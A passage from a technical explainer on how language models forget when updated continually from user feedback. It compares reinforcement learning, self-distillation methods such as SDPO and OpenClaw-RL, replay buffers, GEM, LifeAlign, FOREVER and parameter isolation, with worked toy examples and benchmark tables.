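| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. Supervised training led to more learning on the first task, so reinforcement learning wasn't better in every respect. Software can check the answers to all these language tasks, whereas a thumbs-up from a user is a much noisier reward.

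### Does KL divergence cause the forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence of the starting model from the fine-tuned one, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can compute it without any old data, which would be convenient when training on a stream of user feedback.

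The researchers did most of this search on a small image network, because reinforcement learning on a language model takes too much compute to repeat many times. The network first learned two tasks together, one with handwritten digits and one with pictures of clothing. In the digit task, any digit with the same parity as the one shown was correct, so for a picture of a 4 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many output distributions therefore solve the task, just as a chat prompt has many good answers. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at the clothing task.

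In this small network, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same kind of curve explained 34% when based on the size of the weight changes, 58% when those changes were weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC, and 52% to 55% when based on changes in the network's internal activity. In the language models, the KL divergence curve explained 71%. The researchers also tested the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. The apparent sparsity came from a low-precision number format that rounded away tiny weight changes. With a more precise format, the sparsity vanished and the models performed identically.

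KL divergence could predict forgetting without causing it, because more aggressive training changes many things about a network at once. In the most convincing test of whether it is a cause, Shenfeld and colleagues kept supervised training and changed only the labels. When they drew each image's label from the old network's own probabilities, restricted to the correct digits (the fourth column of the first table), the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. When they used arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit, it forgot more, and two different arbitrary labelings fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence.

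Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from the answers rather than the algorithm.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in that it makes wrong answers less likely. To separate the effects of the two differences, the researchers trained models on the chemistry questions with two more methods. The first reinforced the model's own correct answers and ignored the wrong ones, and it behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning. The second, a relative of DPO called SimPO, used correct and incorrect answers from other models. It made wrong answers less likely but caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

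This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters, but weaker evidence that KL divergence on new prompts is the cause of forgetting. The test with the old network's own labels used only the small image network, and changing the labels also changes how far the weights and internal features move. Two updates can also change the answers to new prompts equally but cause different amounts of forgetting. In the warnings model from the section on interference, the weights (0, 1) and (0, 2) both give no warnings on stretching, so their change on the new prompt is identical, yet the first loses a warning on drug doses and the second keeps both. Change on the new task can indicate how much a typical update disturbs the model, but it does not directly measure forgetting, which happens on the old prompts.

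Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified a mechanism for the link, and Chen and colleagues found that it did not always hold in their experiments. *RL's Razor* includes one measurement outside the new task. It compared the model's internal features on random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. Their similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, at similar accuracy on the new task.

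*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a related result for the same 3-billion-weight model on science questions. Supervised training damaged more of the model's circuits (groups of components that carry out a function together) than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning was slower to learn the new task. Again, KL divergence in the outputs did not fully predict the forgetting.

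If divergence on the new task were the main cause of forgetting, an explicit penalty on it should reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained with and without the penalty and got similar results, except with Llama models on instruction following. The image experiments in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* also showed only small differences. The penalty may have little effect because on-policy training already keeps the divergence low. Luo and colleagues misread *RL's Razor* as partly crediting GRPO's KL penalty for the lower forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one.

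### How fresh the answers have to be

Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on a fixed set of a model's own correct answers caused far more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain. They had the starting model answer all the training prompts, used software to discard the wrong answers, and trained the model on the rest for two passes.

They then had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass. This version matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the new task, and it lost at most slightly more elsewhere than reinforcement learning did. Stored answers become outdated because the model changes during training. Each further pass over them probably makes them more likely at the expense of other good answers.

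Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with bell curves. The target has two separate peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model is a single bell curve, it can reach the new peak only by leaving the old one. In this case, reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old peak than supervised training (0.70 against 0.64, for the same gain). When the model has two curves, reinforcement learning moved one to the new peak and left the other almost unchanged, while supervised training lost 0.12. They argue that real language models resemble the second case. If so, the benefit of on-policy data depends on the model being able to represent old and new behaviour separately.

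Logged user feedback therefore loses value as the model is updated. Reactions from three months and several updates ago concern answers that the current model may no longer give. Short update cycles, such as Cursor's five-hour cycle, limit the problem.

### Reinforcement learning still forgets

Most of the language experiments above trained on one new task. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes images and text, on five in a row. They suspected that earlier studies had underestimated forgetting because some used datasets years older than the models, whose pretraining may have included the same material. Luo and colleagues used only datasets from 2025.

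With supervised fine-tuning, the average score fell from 62.8% right after each task to 40.3% at the end of the sequence. It fell from 59.3% to 48.5% with GRPO and no penalty, and from 70.1% to 55.9% with GSPO, a newer variant. On eleven general benchmarks, the starting model averaged 59.5, compared with 44.9 after supervised training, 53.1 after GRPO and 50.9 after GSPO. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but losing six to nine points on those benchmarks after only five updates would be serious for a product.

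A model can also forget within a single training run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual test prompts during reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems. Models lost the ability to solve some prompts and did not recover it, a loss that a rising average score can hide. Mixing a model's earlier successful answers back into training helped it keep more of the problems it could solve at least once in many attempts.

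### SDPO: rereading an answer with the user's reply in view

The rewards so far came from software that knows the correct answer, but a chat user usually just replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the name SDPO, for self-distillation policy optimisation, for their method of comparing each token's probability with and without the user's reply in the prompt. For token i of the answer y, with x as the conversation so far and o as the reply, the training signal is

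signal = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

In the earlier "YES or NO only" example, the user objected to the answer "YES, water is wet." With invented probabilities, the first tokens of that answer might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 |
| the comma | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
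| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |

The update raises the probability of YES and lowers the probability of the comma, where the answer went wrong. It lowers the probability of "water" only slightly, because a sentence about water is still likely after the comma. A thumbs-down would have lowered all three tokens equally, including the correct YES.

The target is the same model with the user's reply added to its prompt, so it's usually close to what the model already does. The signal shrinks to zero once the model answers the same way with and without the objection, so training has a natural stopping point. Irrelevant replies have almost no effect. When the simulated user followed an email draft with "What is 27*4?", the signals were near zero throughout the draft. A reply asking for a more formal tone produced strongly negative signals on words such as "Hey" and "Quick".

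Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, when the user is ideal and the model treats replies as perfect evidence, the average signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden satisfaction minus a normalising term. Real users and models only roughly meet these conditions.

### SDPO on logged conversations

For their test on real users, the researchers chose 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained signs of feedback, such as complaints or requests for changes. These yielded about 50,000 triples of context, answer and reply. They trained several models on these data and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness), IFEval (following exact instructions), Arena-Hard (hard prompts, mostly mathematics and code) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge). For comparison, they fine-tuned the smaller model to reproduce the logged answers.

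| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| After SDPO | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| After SDPO | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |

SDPO improved the larger model on every test in the table. On three further benchmarks of truthfulness and common sense, that model's scores changed by less than the standard error. The smaller model scored much higher on helpfulness and slightly lower on mathematics and code. When the larger model was trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, its AlpacaEval score still rose, to 50.7, but its score on the hard prompts fell slightly, to 13.4.

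The fall from 37.9 to 18.9 under supervised training was due to the quality of the logged answers as well as forgetting. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is weaker than Qwen3-4B on many of the benchmarks. Users also expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Supervised training therefore taught the model to copy answers that were often worse than its own.

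The test gives only limited evidence about on-policy learning because SDPO also trained on answers that other models had written. Its advantage here came from the signal, which can lower the probability of a bad token, rather than from fresh answers.

### SDPO with simulated users

The online experiments used the model's own answers, and a language model simulated the user. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who preferred short, casual texts for beginners. The user never listed these preferences and only reacted to each summary. A judge preferred the updated model to the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200.

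In a second run, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon changed its style to match, which shows plasticity. Losing the old style isn't forgetting in the sense used here, because the user no longer wanted it.

A third experiment tested retention directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 interactions with simulated users, 500 for each of three preferences in turn: no emojis, no filler praise such as "Good question", and short answers with little formatting. For each preference, they compared later versions of the model with the version from just before training on that preference. Win rates on the earlier preferences stayed high while the model learned the later ones.

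These three preferences were compatible, and all favour plainer answers. Training on the third may have reinforced the first, since a short answer with little formatting is unlikely to contain emojis. Claude Haiku 4.5 both played the users and judged the results, so any quirks it has would affect both the feedback and the judgments. The researchers tested general abilities only after training on the logs, so the online runs don't show whether 1,500 updates of this kind harm the model's mathematical ability or factual knowledge.

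### OpenClaw-RL: votes and hints in one loss

SDPO puts the whole reply into the prompt. Wang and colleagues instead use a judge model's majority vote on the reply, which they call the evaluative signal, and its short hint, which they call the directive signal. "Thanks, looks good" yields a vote but no hint. The two signals enter one loss with equal weight:

loss = reward loss + hint loss

The reward loss is that of GRPO. GRPO normally compares several answers to the same prompt, but a live user sees only one, so the vote of +1, 0 or −1 replaces the comparison. For the hint loss, the software takes the model's four most probable tokens at each position of the answer and checks how the hint changes their probabilities. The push on a token v is

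push = (v's share of the four tokens' total probability) × clip( log π(v | with hint) − log π(v | without hint) )

where "clip" cuts off any value below −1 or above +1. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, so the first token's share is 0.63. If the hint lowers its probability from 0.60 to 0.006, the log difference is −4.6. Without clipping the push would be −2.9, and with clipping it is −0.63. A second limit, from PPO, removes the incentive to go on once a token's probability has risen by 28% or fallen by 20% since the model wrote the answer.

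The clipping matters because some log differences were extreme. In a separate experiment on mathematics with tools, the model's answers kept getting longer during training. By the end, half of them hit the length limit without clipping, compared with a fifth with clipping. Wang and colleagues also had the judge write three hints and chose the one that changed the model's list of likely tokens least. Like sampling from the model itself, this keeps the training target near the current policy. A 32-billion-weight model adapted in about 12.5 sessions with hints chosen this way, compared with 16.1 with random hints.

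### Sessions to adapt, and the missing retention test

The main experiment simulated three people who use an AI agent for school mathematics. A student wanted homework solutions without the bold text and numbered lists typical of AI. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!" The users never mentioned these preferences in the opening message of a session. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the model's first answer satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions, and averaged the results over five runs.

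They compared training against two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, which store information about the user as text outside the model and add it to the prompt.

| Method | Three users share one model | Each user has a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Reward loss only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint loss only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The result of 10.3 sessions against 14.5 holds only when the three users share a model. With separate models the advantage almost disappears, and for the student, training took 19.2 sessions while Mem0 took 13.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three goals are linked within the model, so learning one helps with the others. The three users also have different jobs, so their wishes never clash on the same task. Adding a second teaching assistant who wanted very short comments would have made the test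 harder.

OpenClaw-RL does not measure retention. The count ends when the model has satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions. The researchers did not test older abilities before and after training, or check whether the student's style survived further training. In their experiments with other kinds of agent, they also tracked only the task being trained.

This omission favours weight updates in the comparison, because memory systems leave the weights alone and so can't cause catastrophic forgetting. Their drawback is the extra text in every prompt. An update can also overshoot. In one published example, the model's comment on a pupil's work before training was "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it wrote five short paragraphs of praise with emojis. The simulated teacher may like this, but a retention test would show whether the model had also started writing this way for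 other users.

### Writing the preferences down before training

Weight updates and text memory can also work together. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) adds a written description of the user to SDPO. After each stretch of conversation, the model writes a few hypotheses, such as that the user prefers advice with concrete steps, and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5. It regularly reviews the latest five sets, merges duplicates and drops hypotheses that the evidence no longer supports.

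Training then compares two versions of the same model, as in SDPO. Both have the hypotheses in their prompt, but only one also has the user's next message. Because the hypotheses already describe part of what the user wants, the two versions should differ less and the training target should be easier to learn.

In the test closest to a live stream, the researchers simulated eight users with three style preferences each and trained a separate model for each user over 250 interactions. Qwen3.5-4B's average win rate against the untrained model was 88.9% with hypotheses and 84.5% with self-distillation on the raw conversation history. The difference was smaller for Qwen3.5-9B, at 90.3% and 89.0%. For a 4-billion-weight Gemma model, hypotheses lowered the win rate slightly, from 87.0% to 86.3%, but adding a summary of the conversation to them raised it to 90.0%.

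The raw-history version of Gemma did well at first but declined as the history grew. When the history no longer fit in the prompt, the software kept only the most recent part, so the model may have lost early evidence from its prompt rather than from its weights. The version with hypotheses also updated its weights throughout but stayed stable, which suggests that the missing text was at least part of the problem.

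The written hypotheses helped even an untrained model. On a task of predicting which flight a user would choose, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B was right 41.7% of the time. Adding the trained model's hypotheses to its prompt raised this to 53.6%, and training raised it to 76.0%.

In another test, a single model learned from 300 users at once, each with their own description. It won 67.7% of comparisons with the untrained model for those users, and 68.1% for 250 people who were not in the training data. The model apparently learned how to use a description, while the personal details stayed in the text. In principle, a developer could respond to a user's change of mind by editing the text, without undoing anything in the shared weights. However, Hwang and colleagues did not test changing preferences or measure whether training on these interactions harmed the models' older abilities.

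## Replay: training again on old examples

Training on a model's own fresh answers reduces forgetting but doesn't stop it, because this week's prompts carry no information about what users wanted last month. Replay brings that information back. The developer keeps some old examples in a buffer, a store of limited size, and trains on them together with the new ones:

loss = loss on new examples + λ × loss on a sample from the buffer

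A larger λ gives the old examples more weight. Drawing more of each batch from the buffer has much the same effect.

The training method determines what the buffer must contain. Supervised fine-tuning needs a prompt and a good answer, and DPO needs a prompt with a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning needs only the prompt if the current model writes a new answer and a reward model scores it.

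### Choosing what to keep

A feedback stream soon outgrows any buffer, so the developer needs a rule for discarding examples. The simplest rule, a recent window, keeps only the last m examples.

Reservoir sampling gives every example in the stream the same chance of being in the buffer. It stores the first m examples, then adds each later example, the nth, with probability m/n, replacing a randomly chosen stored example. An example already in the buffer stays there with probability 1 − (m/n) × (1/m) = (n − 1)/n. Since it was in the buffer beforehand with probability m/(n − 1), its overall probability of being there is now m/n, the same as for the new example.

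A third option is to sort the examples by topic and give each topic an equal share of the buffer. Suppose a chatbot has collected 100,000 reactions on 20 topics. Only 500 of them were about drug doses, and all of those came in the first half of the stream. The buffer holds 1,000 reactions.

| Rule | Dose examples in the buffer | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recent window | 0 | Topics disappear when users stop raising them |
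| Reservoir sampling | About 5 | Rare topics get very few places |
| Equal share per topic | 50 | Every example needs a topic label |

### Replay in the warnings model

In the two-weight warnings model, one stored example is enough to prevent forgetting. The model starts at (1, 1), and users complain that a question about stretching should get no warnings. The developer has kept the dose question, which should get two warnings, and trains on both questions. The gradient for w₁ is the sum of the two errors, and the gradient for w₂ is the error on the dose question alone. With a learning rate of 0.5, training goes as follows.

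| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Warnings on stretching (target 0) | Warnings on doses (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

The stored question starts to raise w₂ only after the first step has made its answer wrong, and the weights then approach (0, 2). With λ = 0.1 instead of 1, training approaches the same weights but needs nearly five times as many steps. The dose answer first falls to 1.22 and is still only about 1.85 after 40 steps. The mixing ratio therefore matters most when an update has few steps.

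### Old examples as a limit on the update

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato warn that training directly on a small buffer makes the model overfit the few examples in it. Instead, their method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), keeps the latest examples from every task and requires that the loss on them doesn't rise at any step while the model learns the next task.

To avoid keeping a copy of the old model, GEM checks directions. A small step on the new data raises an old loss when the dot product g_new · g_old of the two gradients is negative. If the product is zero or positive for every old task, the step goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise GEM replaces g_new with the closest gradient that passes the check, which for a single old task is

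g_new − ( g_new · g_old / g_old · g_old ) × g_old

With several old tasks, finding this gradient means solving an optimisation problem with one variable per old task, rather than one for each of the 1.1 million weights in the image network.

In the warnings model, the old gradient is zero at the start, so the first step passes the check and lowers the dose answer to 1.5. The dot product of the old and new gradients is then −0.25, and GEM changes the new gradient from (0.5, 0) to (0.25, −0.25). After that, w₂ rises as fast as w₁ falls, and training ends at (0, 1.5). GEM prevents further damage but doesn't repair the damage from the first step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the dose answer would end at 1.9. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also add a small constant that shifts the corrected step towards improving the old tasks.

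On 20 rotated-digit tasks, GEM reached an average accuracy of 0.86 after one pass through each task's data and 0.89 after five. EWC reached 0.55 and 0.61. Training for five passes on the shuffled data of all the tasks also gave 0.89, so with five passes GEM lost no accuracy by learning the tasks in sequence. In a second test, on 100 classes of photographs, GEM's accuracy rose from 0.487 with 200 stored images to 0.654 with 5,120. But GEM has to compute an extra gradient for every old task at every step.

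### Replay in the history of learning from human feedback

Chatbot developers used replay well before they called their problem continual learning. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a small-talk chatbot that gathered training data from its own conversations. A classifier estimated from each message whether the user was satisfied. If so, the message became an example of what a person would say at that point. If not, the chatbot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The next version also learned to predict the user's answer. The researchers periodically retrained the chatbot on all the old and new data.

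The chatbot picked its replies from a fixed list and was tested on finding the right one among 20. With 20,000 examples of conversation between people, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users and 60,000 replies to the question raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 original examples, the gain was smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. Retraining halfway through collecting the feedback added 0.4 points, probably because the later feedback then concerned the newer model's mistakes. The users were crowdworkers. Every version trained on the original examples, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without replay.

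OpenAI's InstructGPT does show this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 with PPO on prompts that customers had submitted, using a reward model based on contractors' rankings. The contractors liked the result, but the model had become worse at reading comprehension and translation. The researchers then added pretraining text to the reinforcement learning, with eight passages for every answer the model wrote. The objective became

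average reward − KL penalty + γ × average of log π(x) over pretraining passages x

with γ = 27.8. The table gives scores for the model with 175 billion weights when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
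| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Replay recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO alone scored 13.1, and PPO with replay scored 15.2. Adding replay hardly changed the contractors' preferences, so it did little harm to quality.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, but on a model with 1.3 billion weights, even 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the reading scores, and the reward fell sharply. This agrees with the finding that a behaviour penalty protects only the prompts it covers. Replay's extra text doubled the training time, and when the researchers trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on both reading tests dropped slightly below GPT-3's. A feedback stream has no planned end, so a fixed mixture of old text and new feedback may only delay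 forgetting.

Anthropic used replay in a regular update cycle. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and choose between two replies at every turn. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, they mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones, trained new reward models, and then trained a new assistant instead of continuing from the previous week's version. An assistant trained this way can't forget earlier rounds in the usual sense, because it learns from all of them at once.

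The final helpfulness data contained 44,000 comparisons from the first model, 52,000 from a system that generated several replies and kept the one a reward model scored highest, and 22,000 from the weekly models. To test whether the newer data helped, Bai and colleagues trained one assistant on the first 44,000 comparisons and another on about 15,000 from each source. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. The experiment shows that fresh feedback helps when the amount of data is the same, but not how much the old comparisons contributed, because they did not train an assistant on the newer ones alone.

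Other projects used the same cycle. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds with agents that build towers in a virtual world on request. Each round added the new feedback to the old, updated the reward model and trained a new agent. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the Claude and Llama 2 projects with showing that such rounds work, and gives a recipe for repeating them with openly available data and models.

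### LifeAlign: less pressure on pairs already learned

Retraining from the start on everything becomes expensive as the data grow. Newer methods continue from the current model and try to get more protection out of a small buffer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, add a random 20% of each finished task's preference pairs to the buffer and drop the oldest pairs when it is full. For the next task they shuffle the buffer into the new data and train with a modified DPO loss:

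loss = −( 1 − σ(r) )² × log σ(r)

Here r is β times the bracketed term in the DPO loss, so it measures how far the model has already moved towards the better answer. The added factor shrinks as r grows. The table compares how strongly the two losses push r upwards.

| r | Push under DPO | Push under LifeAlign |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (the model has moved the wrong way) | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0 (no movement yet) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
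| 1.39 (odds of the better answer four times as high, with β = 1) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 (odds twenty times as high) | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues write that the new loss is nearly identical to DPO for a fresh pair, but their formula gives a gradient at r = 0 that is only about 60% as large as DPO's.

The second part of LifeAlign, called memory consolidation, changes the LoRA update after training. It first keeps the main directions of the update, enough to account for 90% of its squared size, and discards the rest as noise. It then splits the update into a part that lies along earlier tasks' updates and a part perpendicular to them, and halves the first part before applying the update to the model's weights. If an earlier update pointed along (1, 0) and the new one is (3, 4), the result is (1.5, 4). The procedure treats any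 overlap as a conflict, even when the new update points the same way as the old one and might strengthen it.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six preference datasets in a row, covering instructions, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. A language model judged the answers.

| Method | Average final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training without protection | 39.7 | −9.2 |
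| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| CPPO | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| GEM | 45.2 | −10.5 |
| Plain replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All tasks together | 57.0 | – |

Plain replay beat GEM here, so Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's worry about training directly on the buffer doesn't settle which method is better for language models. Most of LifeAlign's gain came from the consolidation, which alone gave a final score of 55.6, compared with 51.8 for the new loss alone. LifeAlign's advantage over plain replay also depends on the model. It scored 60.8 to plain replay's 57.3 with Llama 3.1 8B, but 60.1 to 59.4 with Mistral 7B. The test covered only the six training tasks, so it didn't measure whether the model kept its earlier general abilities.

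### FOREVER: when to replay

In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) study when to replay old examples. As a small model learned new tasks, its loss on old ones rose by 0.0023 per step in the first 60 steps, but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300. Human forgetting also starts fast and slows down, and people who review material at widening intervals remember it better. *FOREVER* copies a human review schedule of 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days.

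The replay schedule measures time by how much the model's weights change. After each step the software adds the length of the weight change to a running total, and the total after the first 24 steps counts as one day. If that total is 2.4, replays come when it reaches 2.4, 4.8, 9.6, 16.8 and so on, which correspond to days 1, 2, 4 and 7. The next replay therefore comes sooner when the steps are larger. During a replay the model trains on the buffer, and a uniform penalty pulls its weights towards their values at the end of the previous task. The penalty is stronger when recent steps have been large.

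Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, on 15 text generation tasks in a row. They stored 20 examples from each task, or 2% of its data.

| Method | Average final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| New task only | 8.2 | −27.4 |
| EWC | 32.9 | −18.6 |
| Old examples mixed into every step | 34.6 | −14.1 |
| Replay of generated examples | 40.1 | −5.4 |
| FOREVER | 42.1 | −2.9 |
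| All tasks together | 48.2 | – |

The order of the intervals mattered a good deal. On one sequence of tasks, with the same amount of replay, FOREVER's widening intervals scored 42.5, even spacing 40.9 and a reversed schedule 37.2. Measuring days by distance instead of step counts mattered less, since a schedule based on step counts scored 41.3. The small difference is unsurprising, because the seven-day replay fell between steps 140 and 180 when measured by distance and would have come at step 168 by step count. Storing 50% of the old data instead of 2% raised the score from 42.5 to 46.4, a bigger gain than widening the intervals gave over even spacing.

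Distance is only a stand-in for forgetting, as the researchers acknowledge. The length of a task's "day" did not correlate significantly with how much of that task the model later forgot. On a sequence of 30 tasks, FOREVER still ended with a backward transfer of −10.8. Its schedule also assumes fairly long training on each task. A nightly update of 40 steps would probably end before the second replay, in the phase when forgetting is fastest, so a developer running such short updates would do better to mix in old examples from the start.

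### Privacy and deletion

The tasks in these experiments came from public datasets, but user feedback can contain names, addresses and health questions, and replay trains the model on them repeatedly. If a complaint stays in the buffer for 50 updates with two passes each, the model trains on it 100 times, which makes the model more likely to reproduce the text later. Ouyang and colleagues filtered personal information out of their training prompts and took at most 200 prompts from any one customer. They used only prompts from a test interface that notified customers that their data could be used for training.

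If a user asks for deletion, the developer can remove that user's entries from the buffer, provided the buffer records who wrote them, but the model's weights will still reflect earlier updates. Anthropic's 2022 procedure would have handled this well, since the next assistant is trained afresh without the deleted comparisons. A developer who updates one model continuously would have to go back to a version from before the first update that used the data. Li and colleagues cite privacy as a reason to develop a version of LifeAlign without a buffer.

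A developer who can't keep the old training data can keep the old model and have it write similar examples. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, one such method, self-synthesized rehearsal, outperformed mixing in real examples from the 2% buffer on all three benchmarks. Generated examples can still contain private data, because the model may repeat text it has memorised.

They also carry over the old model's mistakes. Hancock and colleagues added about 32,000 of their chatbot's own replies as training targets, keeping only those that the classifier rated satisfactory. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%, and without the filter it fell to 19.3%. A classifier of users' moods is a much weaker check than the software that verified correct answers in the experiments where models learned well from their own answers.

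### Small buffers and DPO

The DPO loss never reaches a minimum, so training easily overfits a small buffer, and the choice of reference model can make this worse. If each update uses the latest version of the model as its reference, every stored pair starts again at a loss of 0.69, as if the model had never learned it. If each update doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the odds of the better answer over the worse grow fourfold. After ten such updates, one user's click has raised those odds about a millionfold.

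Measuring every update from the same original model prevents this restart. LifeAlign's loss then puts almost no pressure on pairs the model has already learned, and COPR's stored targets give each pair a definite stopping point. Repeating the buffer more often helps little anyway. FOREVER scored 42.2 with one pass per replay, 42.5 with two and 42.6 with four, although those tasks had fixed answers instead of preference pairs.

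### Preferences that users have dropped

Replay preserves the preferences in the buffer, including outdated ones. Suppose nine stored pairs from March favour short answers, and one new pair from June favours long ones on the same prompt. If all ten count equally, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(r), the model's implied probability that the short answer is preferred, is 0.9, so the model continues to favour short answers. LifeAlign's loss gives more weight to the pair the model gets wrong, but it is still lowest at about 0.7, which favours short answers.

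GEM can block such a change. If memory holds the old stretching answer with a target of one warning, the first step lowers the answer to 0.5. The old and new gradients are then exact opposites, so the corrected gradient is zero and the answer stays at 0.5 no matter how often users complain.

Dropping the oldest examples, as LifeAlign does, eventually removes outdated preferences, but it removes valid ones at the same rate. Storing each preference with its user and date, and deleting the old entry when the same user contradicts it, is more precise but needs software that can recognise a contradiction. When two users disagree, neither entry is out of date, and the model needs information about whose preference applies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato give the model a task descriptor with each input, so that the same input can have different targets in different tasks. A description of the user in the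 prompt could serve as this descriptor for a chatbot.

### Topics that go quiet

A recent window quickly removes preferences that users have dropped, but it also removes topics that they rarely raise. In a window of 150 examples, the size Kongsilp used, a topic that makes up 1% of the stream is missing 22% of the time by chance. Seasonal topics such as tax returns would be missing for most of the year. Reservoir sampling and equal shares per topic both reduce this risk, and a developer can combine them with a recent window by splitting the buffer.

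None of these rules protects an ability that never appears in the feedback, such as translation from a language few users speak. To preserve such an ability, the developer has to add examples from outside the stream, as Ouyang and colleagues did with pretraining text.

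## Parameter isolation: separate weights for new learning

Replay trains one set of weights to handle both old and new questions. Parameter isolation instead puts new learning in separate weights, so the developer also needs a rule for when to use them.

In the warnings model, the weights stay fixed at w = (1, 1), and the developer adds a correction d and a switch s:

warnings = (w₁ + s × d₁) × x₁ + (w₂ + s × d₂) × x₂

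The switch is 1 for questions about stretching and 0 for all others. Users want no warnings on stretching, so the developer trains d on that question alone, starting from (0, 0). The gradient is the same as in unprotected training, and d ends at (−1, 0). Earlier, this change removed one of the two warnings from the dose answer. Now it has no effect on dose questions as long as the switch is correctly set to 0 for them.

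| Question | Switch | Weights in use | Warnings | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching | On | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Drug doses | Off | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Stretching | Off by mistake | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Drug doses | On by mistake | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

If the switch is set correctly, both answers are exactly right, and the developer has stored no old examples and tuned no penalty. But each new correction adds two numbers to memory, as many as the whole original model uses. Setting the switch also requires information beyond the input, such as the wording of the question, because stretching and sleep both have the input (1, 0).

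The corrections also share nothing with each other. The sleep answer keeps its warning until somebody complains and the developer trains a second correction with the same values. Replay finds the weights (0, 2), which fix both answers at once.
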